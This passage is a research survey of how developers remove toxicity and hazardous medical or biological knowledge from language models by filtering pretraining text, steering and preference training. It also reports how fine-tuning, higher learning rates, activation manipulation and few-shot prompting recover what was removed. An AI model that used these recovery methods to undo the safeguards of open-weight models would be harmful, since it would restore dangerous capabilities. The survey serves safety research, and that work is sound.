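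They also found a simple relation for models that predict the rest of the text equally well. Let f be the share of a skill's examples that stay in training, and let the odds be the probability of a legal escape divided by that of a move that leaves the king in danger. Then

odds(f) = f × odds(1) + (1 − f) × odds(0)

Suppose a fully trained model escapes 98 percent of the time, which is odds of 49 to 1, and a model trained with no examples escapes 41 percent of the time, or 0.7 to 1. Both values are realistic for these chess models. If a filter removes 95 percent of the examples, the odds are 0.05 × 49 + 0.95 × 0.7, or about 3.1 to 1, so the model still escapes about 76 percent of the time. The relation held without adjustment for chess and for the capitals of countries in a 7-billion-parameter model trained on web text. Marosi and Antal had to fit extra parameters for several other skills,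 so the 76 percent is only an illustration.

Models that had never practised a skill also learned it quickly once the examples were added back. The chess models needed less than 1 percent of the tokens that a new model would need, or 3 to 7.5 percent if the count includes a short warm-up without those examples. They needed 2.4 to 16 times as many tokens to learn an arbitrary rule of equal difficulty as to learn the real one, so their head start was specific to chess. Weapons risk can't be inferred directly from these results, but diagnosing a failed experiment or finding a flaw in a program is more like choosing a chess move than recalling a concentration.

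Toxic text that a filter misses acts more like examples of a skill than like separate facts. Toxic documents make up 2 percent of OpenWebText, or roughly 160,000 documents, so a filter that catches 95 percent of them leaves about 8,000. These may have no fact in common, but a model can learn the same small vocabulary and tone from nearly all of them, so their effects add up. The 5 percent of virology papers that a filter misses may instead mention thousands of separate facts once each, so one paper does little to reinforce what a model learns from another. Clean text also helps a model learn toxic language, since offensive words appear in novels, court reports and complaints about abuse.

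The model will probably still be able to insult people because of the leftover toxic documents, but it should do so less often. These are inferences from the counts. A direct test would leave 5 percent of each kind of text in otherwise identical corpora and compare the models.

### Filtering tokens instead of documents

If one clause in a farming article can teach medicine, one solution is to remove the clause and keep the rest of the article. Rathi and Radford tested this on models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous capabilities, which models of that size are too weak to show. They aimed to remove clinical knowledge, virology, immunology and neurology, among other subjects, while keeping general biology and everything else.

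Their main difficulty was getting labels. A person or a large model can easily judge whether a document is medical, but nobody had labels for individual tokens. They made some with a sparse autoencoder, a network that converts the numbers a language model computes internally into a much longer list, nearly all of them zero. Because so few entries are nonzero at once, each tends to respond to one recognisable theme, such as references to health. The labelling took three steps.

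1. Rathi and Radford started from an existing sparse autoencoder for Gemma 2 9B, a Google model. One language model described what each of its roughly 16,000 entries responds to, and another picked out the medical descriptions. After they had discarded the unreliable ones, 600 entries remained.
2. They labelled a token as medical if at least two of those entries responded to it very strongly, at least four standard deviations above their average.
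3. They then labelled any neighbouring token to which at least one medical entry responded, and repeated this until nothing changed. This step captures all of "insert the catheter", where a keyword list would find only "catheter".

Running a 9-billion-parameter model over a whole training corpus would take too much compute, so they used 8.2 million labelled tokens to train a classifier that needs less. It combines two small language models, one reading forwards and one backwards, to use the context on both sides of a word. Its F1 score on web pages was 0.894. F1 combines precision, the share of flagged tokens that are medical, with recall, the share of medical tokens that are flagged, and reaches 1 when both are perfect. Tokens counted as medical if the sparse autoencoder labelled them so, and those labels contain some errors.

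Rathi and Radford compared two ways of using the classifier. Loss masking leaves the medical tokens in the model's input but doesn't train the model to predict them. Removal also masks the loss, and it replaces each medical token in the input with a placeholder. Masking keeps sentences readable, but the model may still learn something from the medical tokens in its input.

#### How much medicine the models lost

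Filtering tokens consistently worked better than filtering documents. In a series of models with 521 million parameters, it removed as much medical knowledge while doing less damage to knowledge of biology.

Rathi and Radford expressed the effect of filtering as the amount of compute an unfiltered model would need to match each filtered model's prediction error on medical papers.

slowdown = compute used by the filtered model / compute an unfiltered model needs for the same medical error

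The slowdown grew with model size for both methods. At 1.8 billion parameters, it was about 30-fold for document filtering and more than 7,000-fold for token removal. Rathi and Radford increased the training data in proportion to model size, so compute grew roughly with the square of the number of parameters. On medical text, the document-filtered model was therefore about as good as an unfiltered model with 330 million parameters, and the token-removal model was about as good as one with 22 million. Their main series included no model that small, so the 7,000 figure is best read as an order-of-magnitude estimate.

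Prediction error somewhat overstates the effect of filtering, because masking acts on it directly, so the researchers also tested the largest models with questions. The filtered models scored close to chance on two multiple-choice medical exams. Their scores in other sciences and the humanities did not noticeably change, though token filtering slightly lowered their biology scores. When the models answered health questions in their own words, token filtering made correct answers far rarer, by a factor given as 10 in one part of the paper and up to 20 in another. When asked how adults usually get botulism, the unfiltered model described contaminated food and the bacterial toxin, while the model trained with loss masking gave bullying, peer pressure and social media as causes.

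#### Fine-tuning the medicine back in

The 7,000-fold slowdown does not mean that restoring the knowledge takes 7,000 times as much work. Rathi and Radford fine-tuned their models on medical papers until they predicted such papers as well as the unfiltered model did. Compared with a model that had learned medicine and then gone through RMU, an unlearning method, the 1.8-billion-parameter models needed 1.5 times as many tokens after document filtering, 3 times after masking and 13 times after removal.

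Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, repeated part of this comparison and found a smaller advantage for token removal. At 1 billion parameters, a model needed 0.23 million tokens of medical papers to catch up after token removal and 0.10 million after document filtering, a ratio of about 2. Rathi and Radford's ratio was nearly 9, though their model was larger and the two teams trained and filtered differently. Both results favour token removal, but the model in *DETER* still caught up after training on only about two novels' worth of text.

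Larger models fall further behind on the filtered subject, but they need a smaller share of their original training to catch up. Marosi and Antal can explain both trends. As a model improves on everything else, examples similar to the missing ones help it less, relative to a fully trained model, but it also learns faster from the missing examples when they are put back.

To catch up here, a model has to predict medical papers well, which depends partly on matching their vocabulary and tone. It may regain that style before it regains the medical knowledge.

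#### Refusing questions on a missing subject

A model that knows no medicine may still answer medical questions, as the botulism example shows, so a developer might want it to refuse. Earlier work on toxicity suggested that filtering could make this harder to train, because models that had seen less toxic text were worse at recognising it. Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary ones. The token-filtered model refused health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing notably more ordinary questions. The document-filtered model refused ordinary questions almost as often as health questions.

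They suggest that the model only has to separate words it was trained on from words it was not. This is easy with medical terms but does not work with toxicity, because a model trained on clean text has still seen most of the words in an insult in other contexts. This explanation also predicts a weakness that they found. Models trained with token filtering were poor at telling neurology from infectious disease, so a developer could not easily make such a model refuse one branch of medicine and discuss another.

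#### Limits of the method

When Rathi and Radford flipped some of the classifier's labels at random, the first few percentage points of error caused most of the loss in the filter's effectiveness. A developer with a poor classifier can compensate by flagging more text, but the model then loses more of what it should keep. Starting the filter 40 percent of the way through training also made it about ten times less effective.

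The classifier also identifies text about medicine, which is not quite the same as text that makes a model better at medicine. A passage on statistics might improve a model's diagnoses without containing any medical terms. For an ability that a model learns from general text, such as finding software flaws, this mismatch could be the main difficulty in finding the relevant text.

It is also uncertain how far the results extend to larger models. Rathi and Radford used labels from models far more capable than the ones they were training, but a company training the most capable model would have no better model to label its data. They also warn that the trend could reverse, because a sufficiently large model might learn a dangerous capability from the few samples that filtering misses. Even a single remaining mention, which hardly matters to a model with 360 million parameters, might be enough.

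## Filtering the training text: different results for toxicity and for knowledge

Developers can delete unwanted text before training a model if they can find it. So far this has worked better for dual-use biology than for toxicity, but the experiments differ in so many ways that part of the gap may come from how researchers tested the models.

### Toxic text can make a model easier to detoxify

*A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (Longpre et al., 2023) provided early evidence against filtering out toxicity. Models trained on text filtered for toxicity were worse at identifying toxic language and at answering questions in most subject areas. Developers seemed to face a tradeoff between making a model less abusive and keeping it capable.

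Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, doubted that this was the right choice, because few people use a model straight after pretraining. They suspected that a model trained on more toxic text might end up less toxic after a developer had worked on it. To test this, they trained copies of Olmo-1B, an open model with about 1 billion parameters, on the same amount of C4, a web corpus already cleaned of most toxic text. They added different amounts of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for its lack of moderation. The share of 4chan text ranged from 0 to 25 percent, and the total from 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens.

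Li, Chen and colleagues then steered the models. Steering means finding a direction in a model's internal activations that separates toxic from harmless text, then pushing the activations away from the toxic side while the model writes. They did this in 30 of the model's attention heads, the components that relate one word to another, choosing heads whose activations separated the two kinds of text well.

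The table compares the clean model with the one trained on 10 percent 4chan text. Toxicity is a Perspective score out of 100 for the model's continuations of two sets of prompts. Loss is the prediction error on ordinary web text, so a rise means the treatment has damaged the model.

| Training text | Steering | Toxicity, ToxiGen | Toxicity, RealToxicityPrompts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | None | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
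| Clean | Weak | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| Clean | Medium | 28.3 | 20.4 | 2.72 |
| Clean | Strong | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| 10% 4chan | None | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| 10% 4chan | Weak | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| 10% 4chan | Medium | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| 10% 4chan | Strong | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |

Without steering, the clean model was less toxic than the model trained partly on 4chan text. Weak steering reversed this. On ToxiGen, the clean model's score fell only from 41.4 to 36.3, while the 4chan model's fell from 49.5 to 16.3, and neither lost much general ability. With a written instruction to be respectful, the 4chan model also scored lower than the clean model, at 29.1 compared with 32.1 on ToxiGen and 24.8 compared with 31.0 on RealToxicityPrompts. Above 10 percent 4chan text, toxicity under steering rose again but stayed below the clean model's.

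#### The entanglement explanation

Li, Chen and colleagues think that toxic text gives a model a cleaner internal representation of toxicity. A network has to represent more features (recognisable properties of text) than it has dimensions, so the directions that stand for them overlap. If vᵢ is a vector of length 1 in the direction of feature i, its entanglement is its largest overlap with any other feature:

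Eᵢ = max |vᵢ · vⱼ|, over all j ≠ i

If toxicity and informality overlap by 0.8, pushing the activations one unit away from toxicity also pushes them 0.8 units away from informality, and the model starts to sound stiff. With an overlap of 0.1, the same push would hardly affect its informality.

A rare feature should get a worse direction, because the network gains little by separating it from the others. Li, Chen and colleagues tested this in a tiny network that had to store 12 sequences in 4 dimensions. The most even arrangement possible still has an entanglement of √((12 − 4)/(11 × 4)), or about 0.43, and the common sequences averaged about 0.8. Rare sequences had higher entanglement, which fell towards that average as the sequences became more frequent in training.

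"When Bad Data Leads to Good Models" could not list all the features in Olmo-1B, so it measured how well a simple classifier could detect toxicity from each attention head. Average accuracy was only about 1 percentage point higher with 25 percent 4chan text in the training data than with none. However, the 4chan text increased the number of heads from which the classifier detected toxicity very accurately, and steering uses only the heads with the highest accuracy.

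The results under strong steering fit this explanation less well. If the 4chan model had a cleaner direction for toxicity, strong steering should have damaged it less than it damaged the clean model. Instead, the 4chan model's loss rose by 0.61 (a rise in perplexity from about 14 to 25), compared with 0.28 for the clean model. The same nominal strength may push the two models by different amounts, so comparing them at equal loss is fairer. The 4chan model under medium steering and the clean model under strong steering had similar losses, 2.85 and 2.88. In that comparison, the 4chan model was much less toxic on ToxiGen (8.2 against 19.8) but slightly more toxic on RealToxicityPrompts (14.3 against 13.3). The benefit of toxic training text is therefore clear under light steering, but under heavier steering it depends on the prompts.

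The gap between the clean model and the 4chan model also depends on the detoxification method. Direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of answers to prefer the better one, left the clean model at 38.9 on ToxiGen and the 4chan model at 27.5. Ordinary fine-tuning on good answers left them almost equal, at 39.3 and 37.6. Li, Chen and colleagues also attacked the strongly steered models with 200 adversarial prompts, which succeeded 46 percent of the time against the clean model and 38.5 percent against the 4chan model, a difference that could be due to chance.

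### Changing toxic text instead of deleting it

A developer can also keep toxic text in the corpus and change what the model learns from it. In *Safety Pretraining* (2025), the language model Llama 3.1 8B rewrote harmful web text so that it explained the risks. The rewritten text had to keep the essential facts, and every sentence had to be safe to read on its own. This produced more than 100 billion tokens of rewritten text.

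Filtering that preserves the facts suits toxicity, because a model can learn what an insult is, and why people object to it, from text that doesn't insult anyone. The same approach fails for a virus protocol because the facts themselves are hazardous.

Another option is to label the training text. In *Adding Instructions during Pretraining*, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2023) marked text as toxic or non-toxic, then put the non-toxic label in the prompt when they used the model. In Li, Chen and colleagues' comparison, a model trained this way scored 19.0 on ToxiGen, less than half the clean model's 41.4, but its RealToxicityPrompts score was hardly better (30.1 against 31.2).

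Two papers cited by Glarou and Jaggi also suggest that pretraining can shape propensities when developers add a signal about good behaviour. *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak et al., 2023) found that such signals can work better during pretraining than in later fine-tuning. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam et al., 2026) found that introducing interventions earlier generally made the resulting behaviour more resistant to further fine-tuning. So the poor results for toxicity are evidence against deletion, but they don't show what other changes to the pretraining text can do.

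#### Understanding toxic text without producing it

Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*, left the toxic text as it was and changed the training signal. A classifier marks sentences as risky or safe, and every token takes the label of its sentence. If p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, the loss for that token is

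- −log p for a safe token, as in ordinary training
- 0 for a risky token in the "masked" version of the method
- −log(1 − p) for a risky token in the "unlikelihood" version, which penalises the model for expecting it

The risky tokens remain in the model's input. If someone answers an insult with "that was uncalled for", the model learns to use the insult to predict the reply, but it isn't trained to predict the insult itself.

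Wang and colleagues tried this on OLMo 1B, whose developers had filtered its training text heavily for toxicity. They took a checkpoint from near the end of pretraining and replaced about 5 percent of the last 4 billion tokens with Reddit documents that had failed the toxicity filter. Then they measured how toxic the model's continuations were and how well a simple classifier could recognise toxic comments from the model's internal activations.

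The original model produced the least toxic text but was the worst at recognizing toxicity. Ordinary training on the Reddit documents improved recognition but led to the most toxic output. Both versions of the new method beat ordinary training on both measures and still balanced the two well after instruction tuning (fine-tuning on example requests and answers). However, the unlikelihood version made the model somewhat worse at predicting harmless Reddit comments.

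Wang and colleagues also trained a model on only the harmless sentences from the same documents, and its recognition did not improve. This supports the view that the 4chan text helped Olmo-1B because it was toxic, not just because it was informal.

#### Whether the same separation makes sense for facts

Wang and colleagues also tried a version for facts. They trained models on documents about invented entities, and the models learned to answer questions about an entity without producing its name. They had copyright in mind, where a developer may want a model to know about a work without reproducing it. But the models omit only the name and still state the facts.

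A model's understanding of hazardous material is itself dangerous. A model that could tell a correct protocol from a faulty one would be useful to an attacker even if it never wrote a protocol itself. For example, if a quantity had 16 plausible values, an attacker could identify the right one from four reliable yes-or-no answers. With toxicity, developers want the model to have this kind of judgement, because a model that can recognise an insult can help to moderate a forum.

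Leaving the text in the input also weakens the removal. The masked version is almost the same as Rathi and Radford's loss masking, and their models relearned medicine much sooner after loss masking than after token removal.

### Removing dual-use biology from a larger model

O'Brien and colleagues wanted a safeguard for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and change. A developer cannot recall such a model after release, and a few hundred steps of fine-tuning (updates to the parameters) had undone most earlier safeguards. They hoped it would be harder to train hazardous knowledge into a model that had never learned it.

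#### The two filters

O'Brien and colleagues began with 24,453 biology papers that Li, Pan and colleagues had collected as a forget set for the WMDP benchmark. A language model extracted technical terms from most of these papers. O'Brien and colleagues kept a term only if hazardous papers accounted for at least 40 percent of its appearances in their collection of hazardous and general biology papers. That left 6,178 terms, including "filoviruses" and more general terms such as "bioinformatics".

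Documents with two or more of these terms made up 8.42 percent of the pretraining corpus. They could then go through a second stage, in which a classifier, a smaller language model fine-tuned on 198,184 labelled documents, selected the ones to discard. Because only the flagged documents needed this second stage, building and running the full pipeline took less than 1 percent of the compute used for training.

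The two main versions of the filter differ less than their names suggest. Training began with a long phase on web text and ended with a short phase that had more scientific papers and practice questions.

- The strong filter used only the keyword list. It removed 8.42 percent of documents in the first phase and 9.36 percent in the final one.
- The weak filter removed the same 8.42 percent in the first phase. It used the classifier only in the final phase, where it removed 4.96 percent.

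The keyword list alone therefore accounted for the 8.42 percent. On a test set that included web pages, it caught 98 percent of the hazardous documents, but only 44 percent of the documents it flagged were hazardous. O'Brien and colleagues accepted these false alarms and set the classifier's threshold very low because they were more concerned about missing hazardous documents. With a conventional threshold of 0.5, the two stages together would have removed only 0.94 percent of the pretraining documents.

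#### What the filtered models knew

Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 550 billion tokens, 500 billion of them in the first phase. The filtered models trained more than once on some of the text that passed the filter, to make up for what had been removed.

O'Brien and colleagues tested the models on WMDP's biology questions in two formats. In the multiple-choice format, the prompt includes four possible answers, and the researchers left out questions that other models could answer correctly from the options alone. In the completion format, the prompt contains only the question, and a program checks which of the four answers the model assigns the highest probability. Random guessing scores 25 percent in both formats. MMLU is a general exam covering 57 subjects.

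| Model | Biology, multiple choice | Biology, completion | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% |

The strong filter brought the model down to chance in the completion format, but in the multiple-choice format the filters removed only between two fifths and half of the unfiltered model's lead over guessing. Some of the remaining lead may come from skill at taking tests. The unfiltered model also had limited knowledge, because O'Brien and colleagues trained it only until it reached 50 percent on the full benchmark. Even if a filtered model recovered fully to the unfiltered model's level, its multiple-choice score would rise by less than 10 points.

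Two other combinations of the filters gave results within about three points of these. The exact choice of filter mattered less than having one.

#### Ten thousand steps of further training

To attack the models, O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned them on the papers in the WMDP forget set, making two passes that totaled 10,000 steps and about 305 million tokens. This favored the attacker, because some of the benchmark's questions came from these papers. The filtered models resisted the attack for the whole run, more than ten times as long as models protected by the best earlier methods.

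A second attack fine-tuned the models on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles with no special connection to biology. For comparison, O'Brien and colleagues had treated an unfiltered model with circuit breaking, which trains a finished model so that hazardous text no longer produces its usual internal activations. Fine-tuning on WikiText soon brought back that model's knowledge of biology. The articles taught it no virology, so the knowledge must still have been in the model. The filtered models' scores did not change, which is good evidence that filtering had not merely hidden the knowledge.

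The filtered models were weaker in other ways. Directly manipulating their activations raised their multiple-choice scores surprisingly far, though not their completion scores. They could also answer questions when the prompt contained the relevant passage.

The 10,000-step attack took only about 17 hours on two high-end graphics processors, and O'Brien and colleagues point out that anyone able to run 100 steps could easily run thousands. They expect finding good training text to be harder, and note that the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make. An attacker wouldn't need the test questions, though, which account for part of that sum.

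#### Teaching the models false biology

If removing hazardous knowledge from the training text helps, adding false information might help more. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, rewrite the forget set in two ways and added the results to the final phase of training. One version changed names, numbers and technical terms while keeping the text plausible to a non-expert. The other replaced the content with school-level cell biology, so that a passage on anthrax became one about mitochondria and chloroplasts.

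Training on the false documents did not work. The models learned slightly more slowly under attack when the test was multiple choice, but in the other tests the documents brought no benefit and often raised the filtered models' scores. The models could not have learned true facts from false statements, so O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the documents made the models familiar enough with biological language to guess better. They also think that rewriting each paper separately produced contradictory errors, which gave the models no coherent false belief to learn.

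The failure matters for anyone judging a removal, because a model may improve on a test of hazardous knowledge without having learned any.

### Why filtered medical models caught up so quickly

Glarou and Jaggi's results seem to contradict these. Their filter removed 20 percent of the training text and caught 99 percent of the medical documents in their test set. Yet their largest document-filtered model caught up with an unfiltered one after training on only 100,000 tokens of medical papers. The filtered models of O'Brien and colleagues withstood about 3,000 times as much text, which is still more than 100 times as much when measured as a share of the original training text.

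| | O'Brien and colleagues | Glarou and Jaggi |
|---|---|---|
| Largest model | 6.9 billion parameters, 550 billion tokens | 1.03 billion parameters, about 21 billion tokens |
| Subject removed | Dual-use biology | Medicine |
| Text removed | 8.42% of documents (first phase) | 20% of tokens |
| Text used to attack | Papers from the WMDP forget set | Papers from PubMed, a medical database |
| Measure of recovery | Correct answers to questions | Prediction error on medical papers |
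| Result | Resisted 305 million tokens | Caught up after 0.10 million tokens |

#### Text loss and question answering

Much of the gap comes from how recovery was measured. Before any attack, the 1-billion-parameter filtered model's loss on medical papers was only 0.21 higher than the unfiltered model's, or about 23 percent higher in perplexity. The filtered model had little to regain because most words in a medical paper are ordinary English or general scientific vocabulary, which it had learned from other text.

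The model also regained its medical knowledge after only 0.10 million tokens of training. Each training step used 40,960 tokens, so this took two or three steps, which is too few to learn medicine.

Glarou and Jaggi checked this on questions too, for models of up to 521 million parameters. They measured the loss on the correct answer:

task loss = −(1/n) Σ log p(tokenᵢ | question and earlier tokens of the answer)

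where n is the number of tokens in the answer. The next table shows how far the 521-million-parameter models were above the unfiltered model on medical questions, first before the attack and then at the moment when they had caught up on medical papers. The last row is a method of their own, which the next part explains.

| Method | Tokens needed to catch up on papers | Extra task loss before | Extra task loss after catching up |
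|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.12 million | 1.37 | 1.54 |
| Token filtering | 0.18 million | 2.64 | 2.34 |
| Filtering plus suppression during pretraining | 1.58 million | 5.33 | 2.32 |

By the time the document-filtered model could predict medical papers as well as the unfiltered one, its answers to medical questions had become slightly worse. With an extra loss of 1.54, it gave each token of a correct answer about a fifth of the probability that the unfiltered model did (e^−1.54 ≈ 0.21). The figure of 0.10 million tokens therefore measures how quickly a filtered model relearns to sound medical, and relearning the facts must take longer.

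The two papers are therefore compatible, but their results might still differ if they used the same test. Glarou and Jaggi also tried several learning rates (how far each step moves the parameters) and kept the one that made their attack fastest. For their smaller models trained with a standard optimiser, the best rates were at least 25 times the one that O'Brien and colleagues report. This comparison is loose because larger models usually need lower rates. But O'Brien and colleagues concede that a different attack might have elicited more from their models, and a higher learning rate is an obvious change to try.

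#### Training against the deleted documents

Glarou and Jaggi designed DETER to improve on filtering alone. It reuses some of the deleted documents as negative examples. After every 50 steps of ordinary pretraining, it takes one step of gradient ascent on the most clearly medical documents, which changes the parameters so that the model predicts that text worse. The ordinary steps in between repair most of the damage to the model's other abilities. DETER adds about 2 percent to the training compute.

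Compared with filtering alone, gradient ascent during training raised the number of tokens needed to catch up on medical papers by a factor of 3 at 113 million parameters, 4 at 224 million, 14 at 521 million and 20 at 1 billion. The same gradient ascent on the same documents raised it by a factor of only 1.06 at 521 million parameters when applied to a finished filtered model, so the difference evidently came from the timing.

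The best time to start active suppression is less clear. At 521 million parameters, starting after 60 percent of pretraining gave a little more resistance than starting at the beginning, but it did more harm to the model's knowledge of biology. Rathi and Radford found that filtering works much worse when it starts late, so the two methods may need different schedules.

Even with a factor of 20, the largest model caught up on medical papers after 2.09 million tokens, or 0.01 percent of its pretraining. In tests that continued well past that point, it still did worse on medical questions than the document-filtered model, but no better or worse than the token-filtered one. DETER seems to slow the return of medical style more than the return of medical knowledge.

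### A test on models filtered for harmful text

O'Brien and colleagues proposed that filtering works for precise knowledge but not for propensities, and they tested the claim about propensities in an appendix. They used two instruction-tuned 1.7-billion-parameter models from *Safety Pretraining*, one trained on ordinary text and the other on text filtered for toxic and harmful content.

They attacked both models in several ways, including fine-tuning on 3,900 harmful requests with compliant answers (five passes, or about 1,200 steps) and prompting with examples of compliance. They then gave each model 250 new harmful requests, and GPT-4o graded whether each response was an attempt to help and whether it was correct and specific.

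The filtered model was only slightly more resistant to fine-tuning and much more vulnerable to the prompts with examples. Circuit breaking protected both models well. O'Brien and colleagues read this as support for their hypothesis, but warn that results from such small models may be weak evidence about large ones.

### How much of the contrast comes from the experiments

Model size is unlikely to be the main reason for the different results, although the models filtered for harmful text were smaller than those filtered for biology. O'Brien and colleagues cite *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, in which Lee and colleagues (2025) reached similar conclusions about filtering out knowledge with models of at most 500 million parameters. In the medical experiments, a filtered model needed about as many tokens to catch up on papers at 113 million parameters (0.13 million tokens) as at 1 billion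 (0.10 million).

A more serious problem is that the two attacks differed in how often they repeated what the model had to learn. All 3,900 fine-tuning examples in the appendix showed the same behaviour, complying with a harmful request, so over five passes the model was trained on it 19,500 times. The biology attack was longer, but it covered thousands of different facts and made only two passes over the papers, so the model may have been trained on many of those facts only a few times. Earlier experiments with invented facts suggest that a small model needs hundreds of exposures to learn one well. A stricter test of the biology filter would therefore repeat each fact many times in different words, and the filtered models might not resist 10,000 steps of such training.

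However, the hypothesis partly predicts this difference in exposure. An attacker can teach a propensity with almost any example of it, but has to supply each fact separately. Sixteen compliant answers in a prompt show a model how to comply with a seventeenth request, but sixteen answers about viruses provide little of the information needed to answer a seventeenth question. No attack could be equally strong against both targets in every respect, so researchers can only report the resources each attack requires.

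The experiments also measured different things. The biology test measured whether a model knew the answer, while the test on harmful requests mainly measured whether the model would give an answer. Nobody tested whether the biology-filtered models had become more or less willing to help an attacker, and there is no reason to think that removing virology papers would change their willingness.

Filtering a model's training text for toxicity does remove knowledge, though. Longpre and colleagues found that models filtered this way were worse at identifying toxic language. Li, Chen and colleagues found that identification improved steadily as they added 4chan text, and Wang and colleagues found it weakest in the model trained on the smallest amount of toxic text. So filtering removed some of the model's knowledge of the subject for both toxicity and biology. In biology that knowledge was the hazard,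 but the developer needed the knowledge of toxicity to steer the model afterwards. The filtered model could still be abusive because abuse requires so little knowledge. Rathi and Radford's token-filtered models fit this account only in part, because they lost medical knowledge but became easier to train to refuse medical questions.

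## Suppressing the target in a model already trained

A developer can filter training text only before pretraining, and few organisations can afford to pretrain a large model twice. A developer who starts with a trained model has to train it further or intervene while it generates text. These methods can sharply lower test scores for both toxicity and hazardous knowledge while changing little inside the model.

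### Steering and preference training against toxicity

To steer a model away from toxicity, a developer needs a direction in its activations that stands for toxicity. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, found one in GPT-2 medium, which has 355 million parameters. As this model processes a text, it holds a list of 1,024 numbers for each token, and every layer adds something to the list. Lee and colleagues trained a simple classifier to recognise toxic comments from the lists in the last layer, and it was right 94 percent of the time. The classifier has one weight for each number in the list, so its weights, W, also form a direction. During generation, the program replaces the last layer's list x with

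x − αW

where α sets the strength. The list then resembles that of a toxic text less closely, and insults become less probable.

Preference training changes the parameters instead. Lee and colleagues used direct preference optimisation on pairs of continuations of Wikipedia sentences. GPT-2 wrote the harmless continuation, y⁺, in the ordinary way, and wrote the toxic one, y⁻, while a program pushed its activations towards toxicity. If π is the model in training and π₀ is a frozen copy of the original, the loss for each pair is

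−log σ(β log [π(y⁺) / π₀(y⁺)] − β log [π(y⁻) / π₀(y⁻)])

where σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1, and β controls how closely the model stays to the original. The loss falls when the harmless continuation becomes more probable than it was originally, or the toxic one less probable. About 6,000 pairs were enough.

Lee and colleagues tested both methods on the 1,199 hardest prompts in RealToxicityPrompts. The average Perspective score fell from 0.453 to 0.245 with steering and to 0.208 with preference training. They had chosen α so that the side effects would be comparable, and perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 21.7 to between 23 and 24 with both methods.

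### What preference training leaves in place

Lee and colleagues then looked for what had changed inside the model. Each of its 24 layers contains 4,096 units called neurons. Neuron i has two lists of parameters, a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ, and it adds

g(kᵢ · x) vᵢ

to the running list x. The function g is close to zero when kᵢ · x is negative and grows when it is positive. The key therefore determines when the neuron is active, and the value determines what it contributes. Some values make swear words and insults more probable.

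Preference training barely changed these toxic values, and every set of parameters in the trained model had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with the original. Small changes in the earlier layers added up to a shift in x, so it matched the toxic keys less well and activated the toxic neurons less. Lee and colleagues concluded that the model had kept its ability to produce toxic text and learned to bypass it.

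To check this, they multiplied the keys of seven toxic neurons by 10. The toxicity score rose from 0.208 to 0.458, slightly above that of the untreated model, while perplexity hardly changed.

This account later turned out to be incomplete. *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (Yang, Sondej and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-2 medium and three newer models by setting the toxic neurons in the untreated version of each to their activity levels after preference training, while leaving all other neurons alone. If the bypass fully explained the drop in toxicity, this should have reproduced all of it. Adjusting the 256 most toxic neurons reproduced only 24 percent of the drop in GPT-2 medium, 16.5 percent in Mistral 7B, and about 3 percent in Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B.

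The rest came from slight changes in activity across all the neurons. Between 52 and 58 percent of the neurons moved the model's output away from toxicity and the others moved it towards toxicity, which left a net reduction. Preference training achieved some of this reduction by making neurons whose values point away from toxicity more active.

The experiment with seven neurons is compatible with this correction, because multiplying a key by 10 does much more than restore the activity that preference training removed. The experiment shows that those neurons can still produce toxic text, but not that preference training worked mainly through them. The finding that matters most for removal, a cosine similarity of 0.99 between the neurons' values before and after training, held up in all four models.

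### Text that detoxifies other models

If toxicity is a general feature of language models, a method for removing it that was developed on one model should work on others. In *UNIDETOX*, Lu, Isonuma and colleagues (2025) tested this with text from GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model from 2019.

1. They fine-tuned a copy of GPT-2 XL on 25,150 examples of hate speech.
2. They generated new text, favouring tokens that the original model found much more probable than the hateful copy did. They excluded tokens that the original found very improbable, to keep the text readable.
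3. They fine-tuned other models on this text.

The second step gives each text x the score

s(x) = log p_base(x) − log p_toxic(x)

Let τ be the change in the parameters from training on hate speech. For a small change, the score is approximately −τ · ∇ log p_base(x), which is large when training on x would move the parameters opposite to τ. Training on high-scoring text should therefore undo toxicity in GPT-2 XL. The derivation does not cover other models, which have different parameters and often split text into different tokens, so only an experiment could show whether the effect carries over to them.

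The table gives the toxicity probability, which is the share of prompts for which at least one of 25 continuations was toxic. The prompts come from ToxiGen and concern people with disabilities, a group not targeted in the hate speech used for training. Lu and colleagues scored the continuations with Detoxify, a free classifier. Random guessing on MMLU scores 25 percent.

| Model | No treatment | Plain GPT-2 XL text | Distilled GPT-2 XL text | DExperts | MMLU before and after distilled text |
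|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-6.7B | 0.82 | 0.59 | 0.17 | 0.65 | 34.4%, 30.2% |
| Falcon-7B | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.27 | 0.25 | 39.3%, 34.0% |
| LLaMA-2 7B | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 41.7%, 36.3% |

The distilled text made all three models much less toxic. OPT and Falcon also improved after training on ordinary GPT-2 XL text, so part of their gain did not come from the contrast between the original and the hateful copy. Ordinary text barely affected LLaMA-2, so its results are the clearest evidence of a shared feature. However, the distilled text worked well on LLaMA-2 only at the higher of two learning rates. At the lower rate, toxicity fell only to 0.45.

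The models also lost between a third and almost half of their margin above chance on MMLU. Some of that loss probably comes from training on the output of a much weaker model, since training on plain GPT-2 XL text lowered LLaMA-2's score by four points.

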